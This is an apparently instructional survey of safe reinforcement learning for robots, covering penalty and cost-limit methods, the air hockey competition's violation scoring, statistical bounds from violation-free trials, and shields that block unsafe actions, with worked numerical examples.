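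In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive cost limit suits wear or battery use, where some amount is acceptable, but is the wrong goal when any cost represents a catastrophe. For those cases, they look for policies that never incur a cost. This goal suits a collision with a person better, but it loses the information a graded cost gives about how bad a violation was.

### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge score

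The air hockey competition gave penalty points for each episode that contained a violation, with the number of points depending on the type of violation. In the qualifying stage, the organisers tested every program in a simulator for 1,000 episodes on each of three subtasks: hitting the puck into the goal, defending against a shot, and moving the puck into a good position. Each episode lasted up to 500 time steps, or 10 seconds. Programs with a total of up to 500 penalty points were rated "deployable", those with up to 1,500 "improvable", and those with more "non-deployable".

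| Violation during an episode | Points | Episodes out of 1,000 that could include it without exceeding 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mallet outside the table area, or more than 2 cm from the correct height | 3 | 166 |
| Joint position limit exceeded | 2 | 250 |
| Joint velocity limit exceeded | 1 | 500 |
| Computation slower than 0.02 seconds per step | 0.5 to 2 | 250 to 1,000 |

The last column applies to programs with only one type of violation. Such a program could move the mallet out of bounds in one episode out of six and still count as deployable.

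Each type of violation adds penalty points only once per episode. A mallet that is too high for one time step adds 3 points, the same as one that is too high for all 500. If the invented log were scored this way, robot A would receive 3 points and robot B 12, even though A spent twelve times as long in violation.

The rules don't include a method for combining the three subtask penalties, but in the appendix's detailed results, every team's overall penalty equals its highest subtask penalty. The winning team received 327.5 penalty points for hitting, 88.5 for defending and 132 for preparing, and its overall penalty was 327.5. The sum of the three, 548, would have exceeded the limit. A program could therefore misplace the mallet in 166 episodes of each subtask, or 498 of 3,000 episodes in total, and still pass.

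The ranking gave teams little reason to reduce their penalties below the limit. Liu, Günster and colleagues ranked teams within the same category by how well they played, so a team that cut its penalty from 400 to 0 gained nothing unless it also played better. The tournament stage was equally permissive, allowing 45 points over a 15-minute match divided into 90 stretches of 500 steps, or half a point per stretch.

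The score also leaves out some dangers. The organisers' list of constraints requires the elbow and wrist to stay above a height of 25 centimetres, but their scoring rules assign no points for breaking this rule. The list also applies the joint limits to the commanded positions and velocities, so a robot could pass this check if it receives a command within the limits but overshoots and moves a joint past them.

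"Deployable" therefore means that a program's violations in simulation stayed below a chosen total, not that it was ready to control a physical arm. The organisers added a separate safety layer before they let the top three teams' programs control one.

### What zero violations prove

A robot that has never violated its constraint in testing may still do so later. Suppose it completes n independent trials without a violation, and its true violation rate is p. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the rate at which this probability is only 5%:

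(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the probability of a clean record would be less than 5%.

After 100 clean trials, the violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 360, the number of trials in a handover experiment covered later, it could be about 0.8%. At that rate, a robot that hands over 1,000 objects a day would violate its constraint about eight times a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 83 hours of continuous testing at 10 seconds per trial. For very small n, the 3/n approximation overestimates the bound, but the exact bound after 10 clean trials is still 26%. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

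The calculation requires trials that are independent and resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Time steps within an episode are not independent, so ten clean episodes of 1,000 steps each count as ten trials rather than 10,000. Repeated trials can also be dependent. If 360 trials consist of ten nearly identical attempts from each of 36 starting positions, the effective number of trials is closer to 36, and the bound is about 8%. The trials also provide no evidence about situations that never came up, such as a child reaching for the object.

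The number of trials depends on whether researchers are evaluating a policy or the method that trained it. Suppose they train three policies from different random starting points and test each for 100 episodes without a violation. Each policy's violation rate is then probably below 3%. But this is only three trials of the training method, so up to 63% of the policies it produces could still fail the same test.

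The bound applies only to violations that the detector can register. If a force sensor at the wrist detects no contact in 360 trials, the elbow may still have hit something in every one.

### Violations in training and in evaluation

Violations during training come from a long series of policies, most of which are then discarded, while an evaluation usually tests only the final policy. A method can therefore have few violations in training and many in evaluation, or the reverse.

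How much constraint violations during training matter depends on whether the robot trained in a simulator or on hardware. Suppose one robot violates its constraint 400 times during training and never in 100 evaluation episodes, while another does so 10 times during training and twice in evaluation. The first has the better record if both trained in a simulator, but on hardware its training violations may have caused enough damage to require replacing several gearboxes.

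Wagner and colleagues explicitly consider only the finished policy because they assume that violations during training happen in a simulator or another controlled setting. In the air hockey competition, teams likewise trained their programs in their own copies of the simulator, where they lost no points for violations. The organisers then evaluated the programs in a modified version with disturbances and lost sensor readings.

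The 3/n rule needs more care with training data. A run of 100 training episodes without a violation can at most give an upper bound on the average violation rate of the policies that produced them. The final policy's rate may be higher or lower than that average, since the last update could have changed its behaviour.

Evaluation results can also mislead researchers who use them to choose which policy to keep. Suppose they save 20 policies during training, each with a true violation rate of 5% per episode, and test each for 50 episodes. Any given policy has about an 8% chance of showing no violations. If the tests are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. The researchers would probably pick that one, and would need new trials to discover that it is no safer than the rest.

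## Can penalties and cost limits keep a robot safe while it learns?

### A fixed penalty

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to penalise it. An engineer defines a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and the robot learns to maximise its reward minus w times the cost. The weight w stays the same throughout training and is hard to choose.

Suppose a wheeled robot can take a fast route that earns 10 points, on which it collides in 20% of episodes, or a slow route that earns 7, on which a skilled robot never collides. It can also stand still and earn nothing. If w points are deducted for a collision, the fast route earns 10 − 0.2w on average, so a skilled robot prefers the slow route only if w is above 15. But suppose a beginner collides in half of its attempts at the slow route and 80% of its attempts at the fast one. At w = 15, the slow route earns it −0.5 on average and the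 fast route −2, so it does best by standing still. With a penalty large enough to keep the finished policy off the fast route, the beginner therefore learns not to move. If the fast route caused collisions in only 2% of episodes, w would have to exceed 150 for a skilled robot to prefer the slow route.

According to *Safe Value Functions* (2021), a mathematical analysis of such penalties, the size needed depends on the discount factor, how the robot moves and the shape of the reward. The cart from the first section shows why the first two matter. If it brakes slightly too late at 1 m/s, it hits the wall almost 0.4 seconds later, or about twenty time steps. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 on impact counts as only about 12 at the time of the mistake. In theory, a larger penalty than necessary does no harm, but in practice it can cause poor exploration and numerical problems.

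Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to squat and found that a well-chosen penalty worked about as well as their own, more elaborate method, but they could not say how to choose the penalty in advance. When they trained a simulated drone to avoid obstacles, larger penalties made training unstable. Even a well-chosen penalty may not protect a robot outside its training conditions, as some air hockey teams found in the competition covered later.

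### A penalty that adjusts itself

*Lagrangian methods* adjust the weight during training. Write J_R for a policy's average reward per episode, J_C for its average cost, and d for the cost limit. The constrained problem from the first section is then equivalent to

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

To see why, suppose the limit is 1 and a policy has an average cost of 5. The bracket is then 4, so a large enough λ can make the expression as negative as we like. If a policy's cost is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. The best choice is therefore the policy with the most reward among those that stay within the limit.

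A learning algorithm can't try every λ, so it alternates between two small steps. It first adjusts the policy towards a higher reward minus λ times cost. It then measures the average cost of a batch of episodes and updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

Here η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The price rises while the robot is over its limit and falls while it is under. Suppose d = 1, η = 0.1 and λ starts at 0:

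| Batch | λ before | Average cost | Excess over limit | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |

The robot exceeded its limit in three batches before it complied. If each batch had 100 episodes and each unsafe time step had a cost of 1, the robot spent 1,600 time steps in unsafe states during those batches. The method itself needs such violations to find the right value of λ, because λ rises only after the robot has exceeded its limit.

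With a larger η, λ adjusts faster but can overshoot. With η = 1, λ jumps to 8 after the first batch, and the robot may respond by standing still. Its cost is then 0, so λ falls by 1 per batch and returns to 1.3 after about seven batches. If λ falls too far, the robot starts violating its constraint again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this update is a form of integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how the cost is changing. With a proportional gain of 0.1 and the same batch costs, λ would be 1.6, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3, so the penalty would be highest while the violations were worst. But the first batch would still run with λ = 0.

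These additions reduced oscillation in experiments, but they need tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied only the derivative gain in a task where a simulated car pushes an object. The violation rate was about 51% with a gain of 1 and 99.8% with a gain of 0.001. In a second task, it was at least 99.8% with every gain tested. *LOCU* (2026) reports that with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of settings kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits.

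### Constrained policy optimisation

An algorithm could reject any update that would break the cost limit instead of waiting for λ to adjust. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tried to do this for neural network policies. Ideally, each update would pick the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the cost limit and lie within a *trust region*, where action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most a set amount δ.

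The algorithm has to predict a policy's cost before the robot has tried that policy. CPO uses the current policy's data to estimate how much more or less cost the new policy's actions would lead to in the states that the current policy visits. But the new policy also visits new states. If an update makes the cart drive a little faster, the cart reaches places near the wall that are missing from the old data, so the estimate leaves out the cost of being there.

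Achiam and colleagues derived a version that allows for this error and is guaranteed to satisfy the limit, provided that the first policy does. It would take very small steps, so they used the plain trust region instead. For that version, they proved a weaker bound on the cost of the next policy π′:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from following π′ for one step and then returning to the old policy. Mestres and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 when they tested CPO. With these values the extra term is 1,400 × ε, so even an ε of 0.1 permits an excess of 140. If each time step costs at most 1, the highest possible discounted cost is only 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. For the bound to keep the excess below 1, ε would have to be below about 0.0007.

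The bound describes the worst case, and actual violations are usually much smaller. But it doesn't account for the errors CPO introduces by estimating costs from a limited number of episodes and solving its update only approximately. The original experiments used simulated robots, so they don't show how many violations a physical robot would have committed.

### Robust safe gradient flow

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that people can stop at any point and still have a safe policy, with high probability. Mestres and colleagues extended a later version, robust safe gradient flow (RSGF-RL), to humanoids and drones. Let θ be the weights of the policy network and V(θ) the average cost minus the limit, so that V ≤ 0 means the policy complies. The algorithm looks for a direction ξ in which to change θ that satisfies

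αV(θ) + ∇V(θ)·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

The middle term estimates how fast the cost changes in direction ξ. If the policy is well within its limit, αV is negative, and the update may increase the cost slightly. At the limit, V is 0 and the cost may not increase, and above the limit, the update must reduce the cost. The last term requires a larger margin for larger steps because the estimate gets less accurate further from θ. Among the directions that meet this condition, the algorithm takes the one closest to the direction it would have chosen based on reward alone.

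In practice, a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) proposes an update, and RSGF-RL changes it only if it fails the test.

If the estimates are perfect and the steps are small enough, a policy that starts within its limit stays within it. Errors in the estimates can make it exceed the limit by c̄, the small amount mentioned in the first section. If the first policy is unsafe, the guarantee is only that the excess shrinks by a factor of (1 − αh) per update, where h is the step size, until it reaches about c̄. A network with random weights is unlikely to be safe on a humanoid that can fall over, so someone would have to supply a better starting policy.

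These guarantees are very weak at the settings used in the experiments. For squatting, αh was 0.00001 and training took about 6,000 updates, so the guaranteed reduction in an initial excess is only about 6% over the entire run. The proof also requires a minimum number of episodes per update, which grows with the number of network weights, and the squatting network had more than 160,000 weights. If each component of the gradient estimate is at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% confidence over the whole run would require about 800 million episodes for every update. The actual run lasted 590 million time steps. Mestres and colleagues note that the policies were nevertheless safer than the guarantees imply.

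The researchers wanted at least 90% of humanoid episodes and 95% of drone episodes to be free of violations. Learning tended to stall when they constrained this probability directly, so they limited a discounted cost instead. Meeting that limit guarantees the target probability when the discount factor γ is 1, but they found a lower γ worked better and used 0.99. For a 500-step humanoid episode, their formula then gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a violation, which is no restriction because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

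The evidence for safety therefore comes from the experiments. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk while keeping its body at least 0.67 metres high, its tilt within fixed angles and its centre of pressure between its feet. It also learned to squat without dropping below 0.4 metres and to crawl without rising above 0.2 metres. Over five training runs per task, RSGF-RL violated these constraints much less often than ordinary PPO. In the squatting task, it was also safer than CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. The Crazyflie drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres away from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. Its violation rate stayed low throughout training.

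Mestres and colleagues published these rates only as curves and gave no violation counts for the physical robots. The physical humanoid performed the learned movements, and the physical drone avoided two approaching obstacles while staying inside its arena.

### Aiming for zero cost

A positive cost limit allows violations by design, but a limit of zero creates another problem for the methods above. Wagner and colleagues point out that λ can then never fall, because the cost can't drop below the limit, so a single bad batch early in training makes the robot permanently more cautious.

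CPO has a different problem when no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit. It then updates the policy only to reduce the cost as fast as possible, without regard to reward. For example, a robot might start outside a room in which turning left earns a reward and turning right sometimes causes a collision. It should learn to go in and turn left. But while it still sometimes turns right, going in more often raises the cost, so CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter.

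Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires less of each update. It calculates the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, requires only a fraction of it (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. They prove that, with a finite number of states and exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value and the reward to the best value possible at that cost. For the practical version, they prove that a small enough step reduces the cost if the gradients are exact, and that it also doesn't lower the reward if the two goals don't conflict. None of these results guarantees a limit on the number of violations during training.

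They trained each method five times on seven simulated tasks, for 20 million time steps per run. SB-TRPO completed 98% to 100% of episodes without a violation in the three easiest tasks, but only 66% to 79% in the other four. These are the results for the level 2 Goal task with the Point robot, averaged over the last 50 episodes of training:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average cost | Average reward |
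|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| CPO | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 17 | 0.11 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |

All four methods had a cost limit of zero or aimed for zero cost, but none came close to zero. CPO was the safest but earned a negative reward. SB-TRPO offers a better compromise between safety and reward, but after 20 million training steps the robot still violated its constraint in about a third of its episodes, so it is not ready to work near people. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with other safeguards when the robot is in use.

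### Rare but severe violations

SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian have almost the same average cost in this table, but TRPO-Lagrangian's cost is concentrated in fewer episodes. Dividing the average cost by the share of episodes with a violation gives about 56 per episode with a violation for SB-TRPO and 81 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Critics of average-cost limits worry about more extreme cases, in which a policy meets the limit because most episodes are harmless, even though a few are terrible.

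Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how common this is. In their example, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10, so its average cost is 10, well within the usual limit of 25. They therefore also calculated the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 for this policy.

They tested finished policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on three simulated navigation tasks. In all nine combinations they report, the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. This is weaker support for the critics than it sounds, because eight of the nine also exceeded the limit on average cost across all episodes, so an ordinary evaluation would have caught them. The exception was CPO in the level 1 Goal task. Its average cost was 19,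 but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 (the CVaR) and accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, compared with over 25 for three of the other algorithms.

Tetteh and Fleming tried limiting CVaR instead of the average. They adjusted λ according to the worst recent episodes, and trained a network to predict the distribution of future costs for each state and action. They also gave the policy its remaining cost budget as an input, and had it minimise predicted violations wherever it was unlikely to stay safe. In the level 1 Goal task, none of the versions they tested brought the CVaR within the limit. As the constraints became stricter, the reward fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130.

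Simulated robots with a speed limit gave the opposite result. On the two tasks where the worst episodes had the highest costs, several methods brought the CVaR within the limit with little loss of reward. One was the ordinary Lagrangian method with a stricter limit on average cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tasks explain the difference. A running robot can often complete an episode that is both safe and rewarding, so the algorithm has good examples to learn from. In the crowded navigation tasks, safe episodes were either rare or earned little reward. The choice between an average and a tail limit may therefore matter less than whether the robot can complete its task safely often enough to learn from those episodes.

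Even a perfectly enforced limit on CVaR could allow a severe collision. In these tasks, each kind of violation adds 1 to the cost per time step, so a high-cost episode is one with many violations. An episode in which the robot hits somebody hard, once, can have a cost of 1. The engineer would need to give that collision a much larger cost, which brings back the problem of choosing a penalty.

Rare events are also hard to measure. The version that adjusted λ used the ten most recent episodes, and the worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses this lack of data with *extreme value theory*, which uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate how bad the rarest ones are. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses it and reports significantly fewer violations during training than the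 methods it was compared with. The estimate is only useful if the rarest accidents resemble the milder ones. For example, data from a hundred brushes against a table leg would be little help in predicting what happens when a child runs in front of the robot.

### A limit at every time step

If the cost limit applies to every time step instead of to an average, safe episodes can't make up for an unsafe one. One way to impose such a limit is to give each state its own λ, so that the penalty can be high near a wall and zero in the middle of the room. A robot has too many states to list, so a neural network has to supply these values. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a network makes the oscillation worse, partly because it can spread a high penalty to safe states near a hazard. The paper adds a second penalty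 that responds immediately, which steadies the learning. But the network still needs violations to learn where λ should be high.

A robot can avoid those violations if its constraints and the way it moves are known. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on ATACOM, a safety layer that uses this knowledge to weaken commands near a constraint. The original layer weakens motion away from the constraint as well as towards it, so a robot that gets close to a wall has trouble moving away.

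Their version first cancels any existing motion that would carry the robot over a limit. It then calculates how the policy's command would change each constraint function k(s). If the command moves the cart towards the wall, k rises, and if it moves the cart away, k falls. The layer adjusts the command only for constraints whose k would not fall.

k(s) ≤ 0 is guaranteed at every time step, including during training, if the model and the constraints are perfect. The constraint functions must also have known slopes, and the robot generally can't be at more limits at once than it has independent ways to move.

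Magliano and colleagues tested the layer in simulation with a seven-jointed Kuka arm playing air hockey, a simpler three-jointed arm, and a drone following a target around a pillar. They trained each version 15 times. Without a safety layer, the Kuka arm didn't learn the task. The drone learned its task, but its final policy still violated its constraints, as did one version of the simpler arm. With directional constraints, all three robots learned faster than with the original layer, and violations were "very low, close to zero".

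That measure adds up how far k exceeds 0 over an episode, and it is reported only as curves. A low value could come from many tiny violations or from a few larger ones in a small number of episodes. Violations were also more frequent than with the original layer early in training, because the new layer lets a policy with little training move more freely. Later, the Kuka arm's faster movements may have caused small violations. The researchers attribute these to a model that left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

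## How does a shield decide which actions to block?

A shield blocks an action if a model of the robot and its surroundings shows that the action could lead to a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically and attach it to a learning algorithm. Penalties and cost limits only start to work after some violations. A shield can protect the robot from the first episode, but somebody has to supply the model.

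### A game against the environment

An engineer first writes a safety rule that states what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time, so a rule can forbid the robot from hitting a wall or from staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The engineer also supplies an abstract model, which lists what the environment might do after each action. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. For a simulated car driving around a block, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

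A program combines the rule and the model into a game between the robot and the environment. To win, the robot must play forever without breaking the rule. The game treats the environment as an opponent, which real surroundings rarely are, because a robot that can win against the worst environment the model allows is also safe in every other environment the model allows.

To find the states from which the robot can always win, the program works backwards from the losing ones:

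1. Put every unsafe state in a set L.
2. Add every state in which each of the robot's actions allows at least one reply that leads into L.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

L then contains all the unsafe states and all the doomed ones. The states outside L form an invariant set, and the shield keeps the robot there by allowing an action only if no reply to it leads into L. The robot always has at least one such action, because otherwise step 2 would have added its state to L. (Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment move first in each round and leave this calculation to a standard game solver, but the reasoning is the same.)

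### A dead end and a pursuer

Suppose a robot and an opponent share a grid of six cells. Cells 3, 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, and cells 1 and 2 form a dead end.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall | wall | 5 | 6 |

The robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, and then the opponent does the same. Neither can move diagonally. A state is unsafe if both are in the same cell, so 6 of the 36 possible states are unsafe from the start.

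If the robot is in cell 1 and the opponent in cell 2, the robot has lost. If it stays, the opponent moves onto it, and if it moves, it runs into the opponent. The first round of step 2 therefore adds this state to L. With the opponent in cell 3 instead, the robot can survive one more round by staying in cell 1. But the opponent can then move to cell 2, which produces the state we just added, so the second round adds this state as well. The full calculation takes five rounds:

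| Round | Added with the robot in cell 1 | Added with the robot in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opponent in 2 | None |
| 2 | Opponent in 3 | Opponent in 3 |
| 3 | Opponent in 4 or 5 | Opponent in 4 or 5 |
| 4 | Opponent in 6 | None |
| 5 | None | None |

A robot in cell 1 is doomed wherever the opponent is, even four moves away in cell 6. A robot in cell 2 can still escape to cell 3 if the opponent is in cell 6 or behind the robot in cell 1. On the loop, the robot is never doomed because it can keep running ahead of the opponent.

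The resulting shield never lets the robot enter the dead end. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 and the opponent is in cell 6. If the robot moves to cell 2, the opponent can trap it by moving to cell 4 or 5. Cells 4 and 5 are both next to the opponent, so the shield only allows the robot to stay in cell 3. A check that looked just three rounds ahead, as the Atari shield of Giacobbe and colleagues did in some tests, would not detect that a robot in cell 1 is doomed when the opponent is in cell 6.

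If the opponent is instead a patrol that never leaves the loop, the dead end is the safest place on the grid, and the same algorithm would let the robot enter it. An engineer who doesn't know how the opponent will behave has to include more of its possible replies in the model, which makes the shield more restrictive.

Rules about time work the same way, except that the state also includes a timer. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each change. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and there may be no outflow. The program calculated that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, for instance, three seconds of inflow could fill the tank.

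Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation as long as the environment does only what the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, after that action, an environment that fits the model could cause a violation no matter what the robot does.

### Masking actions or replacing them

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. With *masking*, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. With *replacement*, the shield substitutes a safe action if the policy chooses an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that masking requires a learning algorithm that can handle such a list. Replacement works with any algorithm but can bias what it learns.

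The bias arises because the robot earns its reward for an action that the policy didn't choose. Suppose the policy chooses to go left, the shield makes the robot go right, and the robot earns 5 points. If the algorithm credits those points to "left", the policy may keep choosing left. If it penalises "left" instead, the policy will probably learn to avoid it, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still choose unsafe actions. In both cases, the shield therefore has to stay on after training. It also has to stay on after training with masking, because a policy that has never tried the blocked actions hasn't learned to avoid them.

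Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If a list contains three actions and all are unsafe, the shield substitutes another action, and the algorithm can update its estimates for all four in a single step.

One test used a 15 × 9 grid, where an opponent circled the centre and the robot had to visit two coloured regions in order without touching the opponent or a wall. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, the penalty for violations. The shielded robots also tended to learn faster, but only one version found the best route. It ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it. Versions that proposed one action at a time, or that lost points for corrections, settled on worse routes.

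On a 9 × 9 grid with four bombs, a large penalty kept an unshielded robot from reaching the maximum reward, but a shielded robot reached it. The model matched the environment exactly in both grids, so the proof had already ruled out violations. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how shielding affects learning than of whether it keeps a robot safe.

### Shields that accept some risk

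A shield that tolerates no risk may be useless on a slippery floor, where almost any step could end badly. *Probabilistic shields* allow an action if its risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′. The risk is therefore the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

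Pranger and Könighofer's MiniGridSafe is a set of simulated grids for testing such shields. In one of them, an agent has to cross slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. Suppose each move has a 10% chance of making the agent slip one tile towards the lava, and any move without a slip gets it off the slippery tiles. On a tile next to the lava, the risk of ending up in the lava is 0.1. Two tiles away, the agent would have to slip twice in a row, so the risk is 0.01, and three tiles away it is 0.001. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore keep the agent at least two tiles from the lava, and a threshold of 0.001 at least three.

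The researchers trained an agent five times with each of these thresholds and five times without a shield. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in until training ended.

In another grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The adversary followed a fixed route, but the shield guarded against the worst moves it could make, with a threshold of zero. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal quickly, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily. Pranger and Könighofer report these results only as curves.

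### How small risks add up

A threshold for each action does not limit the risk of a whole episode. Each action's risk is calculated by assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield lets it take another equally risky action at the next step. If each action carries an immediate 0.1% chance of a violation and otherwise leaves the robot as safe as before, the shield allows every action because each one meets the threshold. The robot then breaks its constraint in about 63% of 1,000-step episodes, like the cart in the first section.

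One remedy is to give the robot a risk budget for the whole episode. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risks allowed at each step add up to at most ε, the robot stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee requires a backup policy that satisfies the overall limit from the start. For a limit of 5% over 1,000 steps, an equal split allows a risk of only 0.005% per step, which may rule out most useful actions.

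*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can, in every environment, both keep the probability of an unsafe outcome within a set limit and leave alone every policy that already meets that limit. For example, suppose a robot may collide in at most half of its episodes, and in each episode it is equally likely to enter either of two rooms. Each room has a careful route, which never leads to a collision, and a reckless one, which always does. A policy that is reckless in only one room meets the limit. A shield that never interferes with such policies must allow the reckless route in both rooms, because it has no information about what the policy would have done in the other room. It therefore also allows a policy that is reckless in both rooms, which collides in every episode and breaks the limit.

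This problem doesn't arise if the limit is zero, since both reckless routes are then unacceptable. For other limits, Heck and colleagues recommend shields that use the episode's history and allow an additional choice only after checking that the worst policy the shield permits still meets the limit.

In one test, an agent had to serve requests before its battery ran out, and the probability of a violation could be at most 1%. An ordinary threshold shield blocked nothing and left the probability at 47.9%, while the new shields kept it at about 1%. In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% limit, one of the new shields allowed 73% of the policy's choices, while a shield that tolerated no avoidable risk allowed 16%.

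How far ahead the shield looks can matter as much as the threshold. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the trained agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. When it looked 100 steps ahead, the figure fell to 0%. Blocking actions later couldn't help because the agent couldn't leave the road it had chosen.

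### Robot arms near people

These shields need a list of every possible state, which isn't practical for a robot arm. Even if we distinguish only 100 angles per joint, a six-joint arm has a trillion possible postures, without counting its speed or the position of anyone nearby.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, avoid this problem by checking only the motion that the arm is about to make. The arm may execute it only if a *fallback manoeuvre* can bring the arm to a complete stop before a person could touch it. Their method works as follows:

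1. Five times a second, the policy chooses a target posture for the arm.
2. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield plans the next short piece of motion towards the target, followed by a fallback manoeuvre that brakes the arm along the same path.
3. The shield calculates the space that the arm will sweep through before it stops, and the space that any part of the person's body could reach in the same time.
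4. If these spaces don't overlap, the arm executes the short piece of motion. If they do, it executes the fallback manoeuvre that passed the previous check.

The arm starts at rest and never begins a motion without a verified way to stop, so it can always stop in time. This is true regardless of what the policy has learned, so the policy can choose any target, even during random exploration.

The braking rate determines how close to a person the arm can work. The arm's joints turn at up to 2 radians per second, and the fallback manoeuvre slows them by up to 10 radians per second squared, so a stop takes about 0.2 seconds. Thumm and Althoff assume, based on an industrial safety standard, that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s. A hand could therefore cover about 40 centimetres while the arm brakes. In normal motion, the arm's joints accelerate and brake at no more than 2 radians per second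 squared to protect the arm. At that rate, stopping would take over a second, and the shield would have to allow for a hand moving more than 2 metres.

The guarantee doesn't rule out all contact, because a person can still walk into the stationary arm. It also assumes that sensors measure the person's position within a known error and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Ace, a Sony robot covered later, also has stopping plans. Barrier filters, covered in the next section, instead adjust continuous commands to keep the robot within its limits.

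### What happened when the arm had to avoid a person

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a recording of a real person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and the starting time by up to a second. Each training run had 6,000 episodes.

In the human-evasion experiment, the shortest path to the goal led through the person, so the arm had to go around them or wait. The unshielded arm collided with the person in almost every episode during the first half of training. In the second half, it still collided in about 25% of episodes, or roughly 750 times, and it never learned to get around them. The shielded arm had no collisions while moving, and it learned to go around the person and reach the goal.

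The shield probably helped the arm learn because a collision ended the episode. An unshielded arm that hits the person on nearly every attempt gets little practice at the rest of the task. The shielded arm stopped and could then try something else.

With random goals, the shield improved safety but not performance. The unshielded arm collided while moving in about 20% of episodes, and the shielded arm never did. Both reached about 65% of their goals, and the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded arm's episodes ended with the person walking into it after it had stopped, and another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

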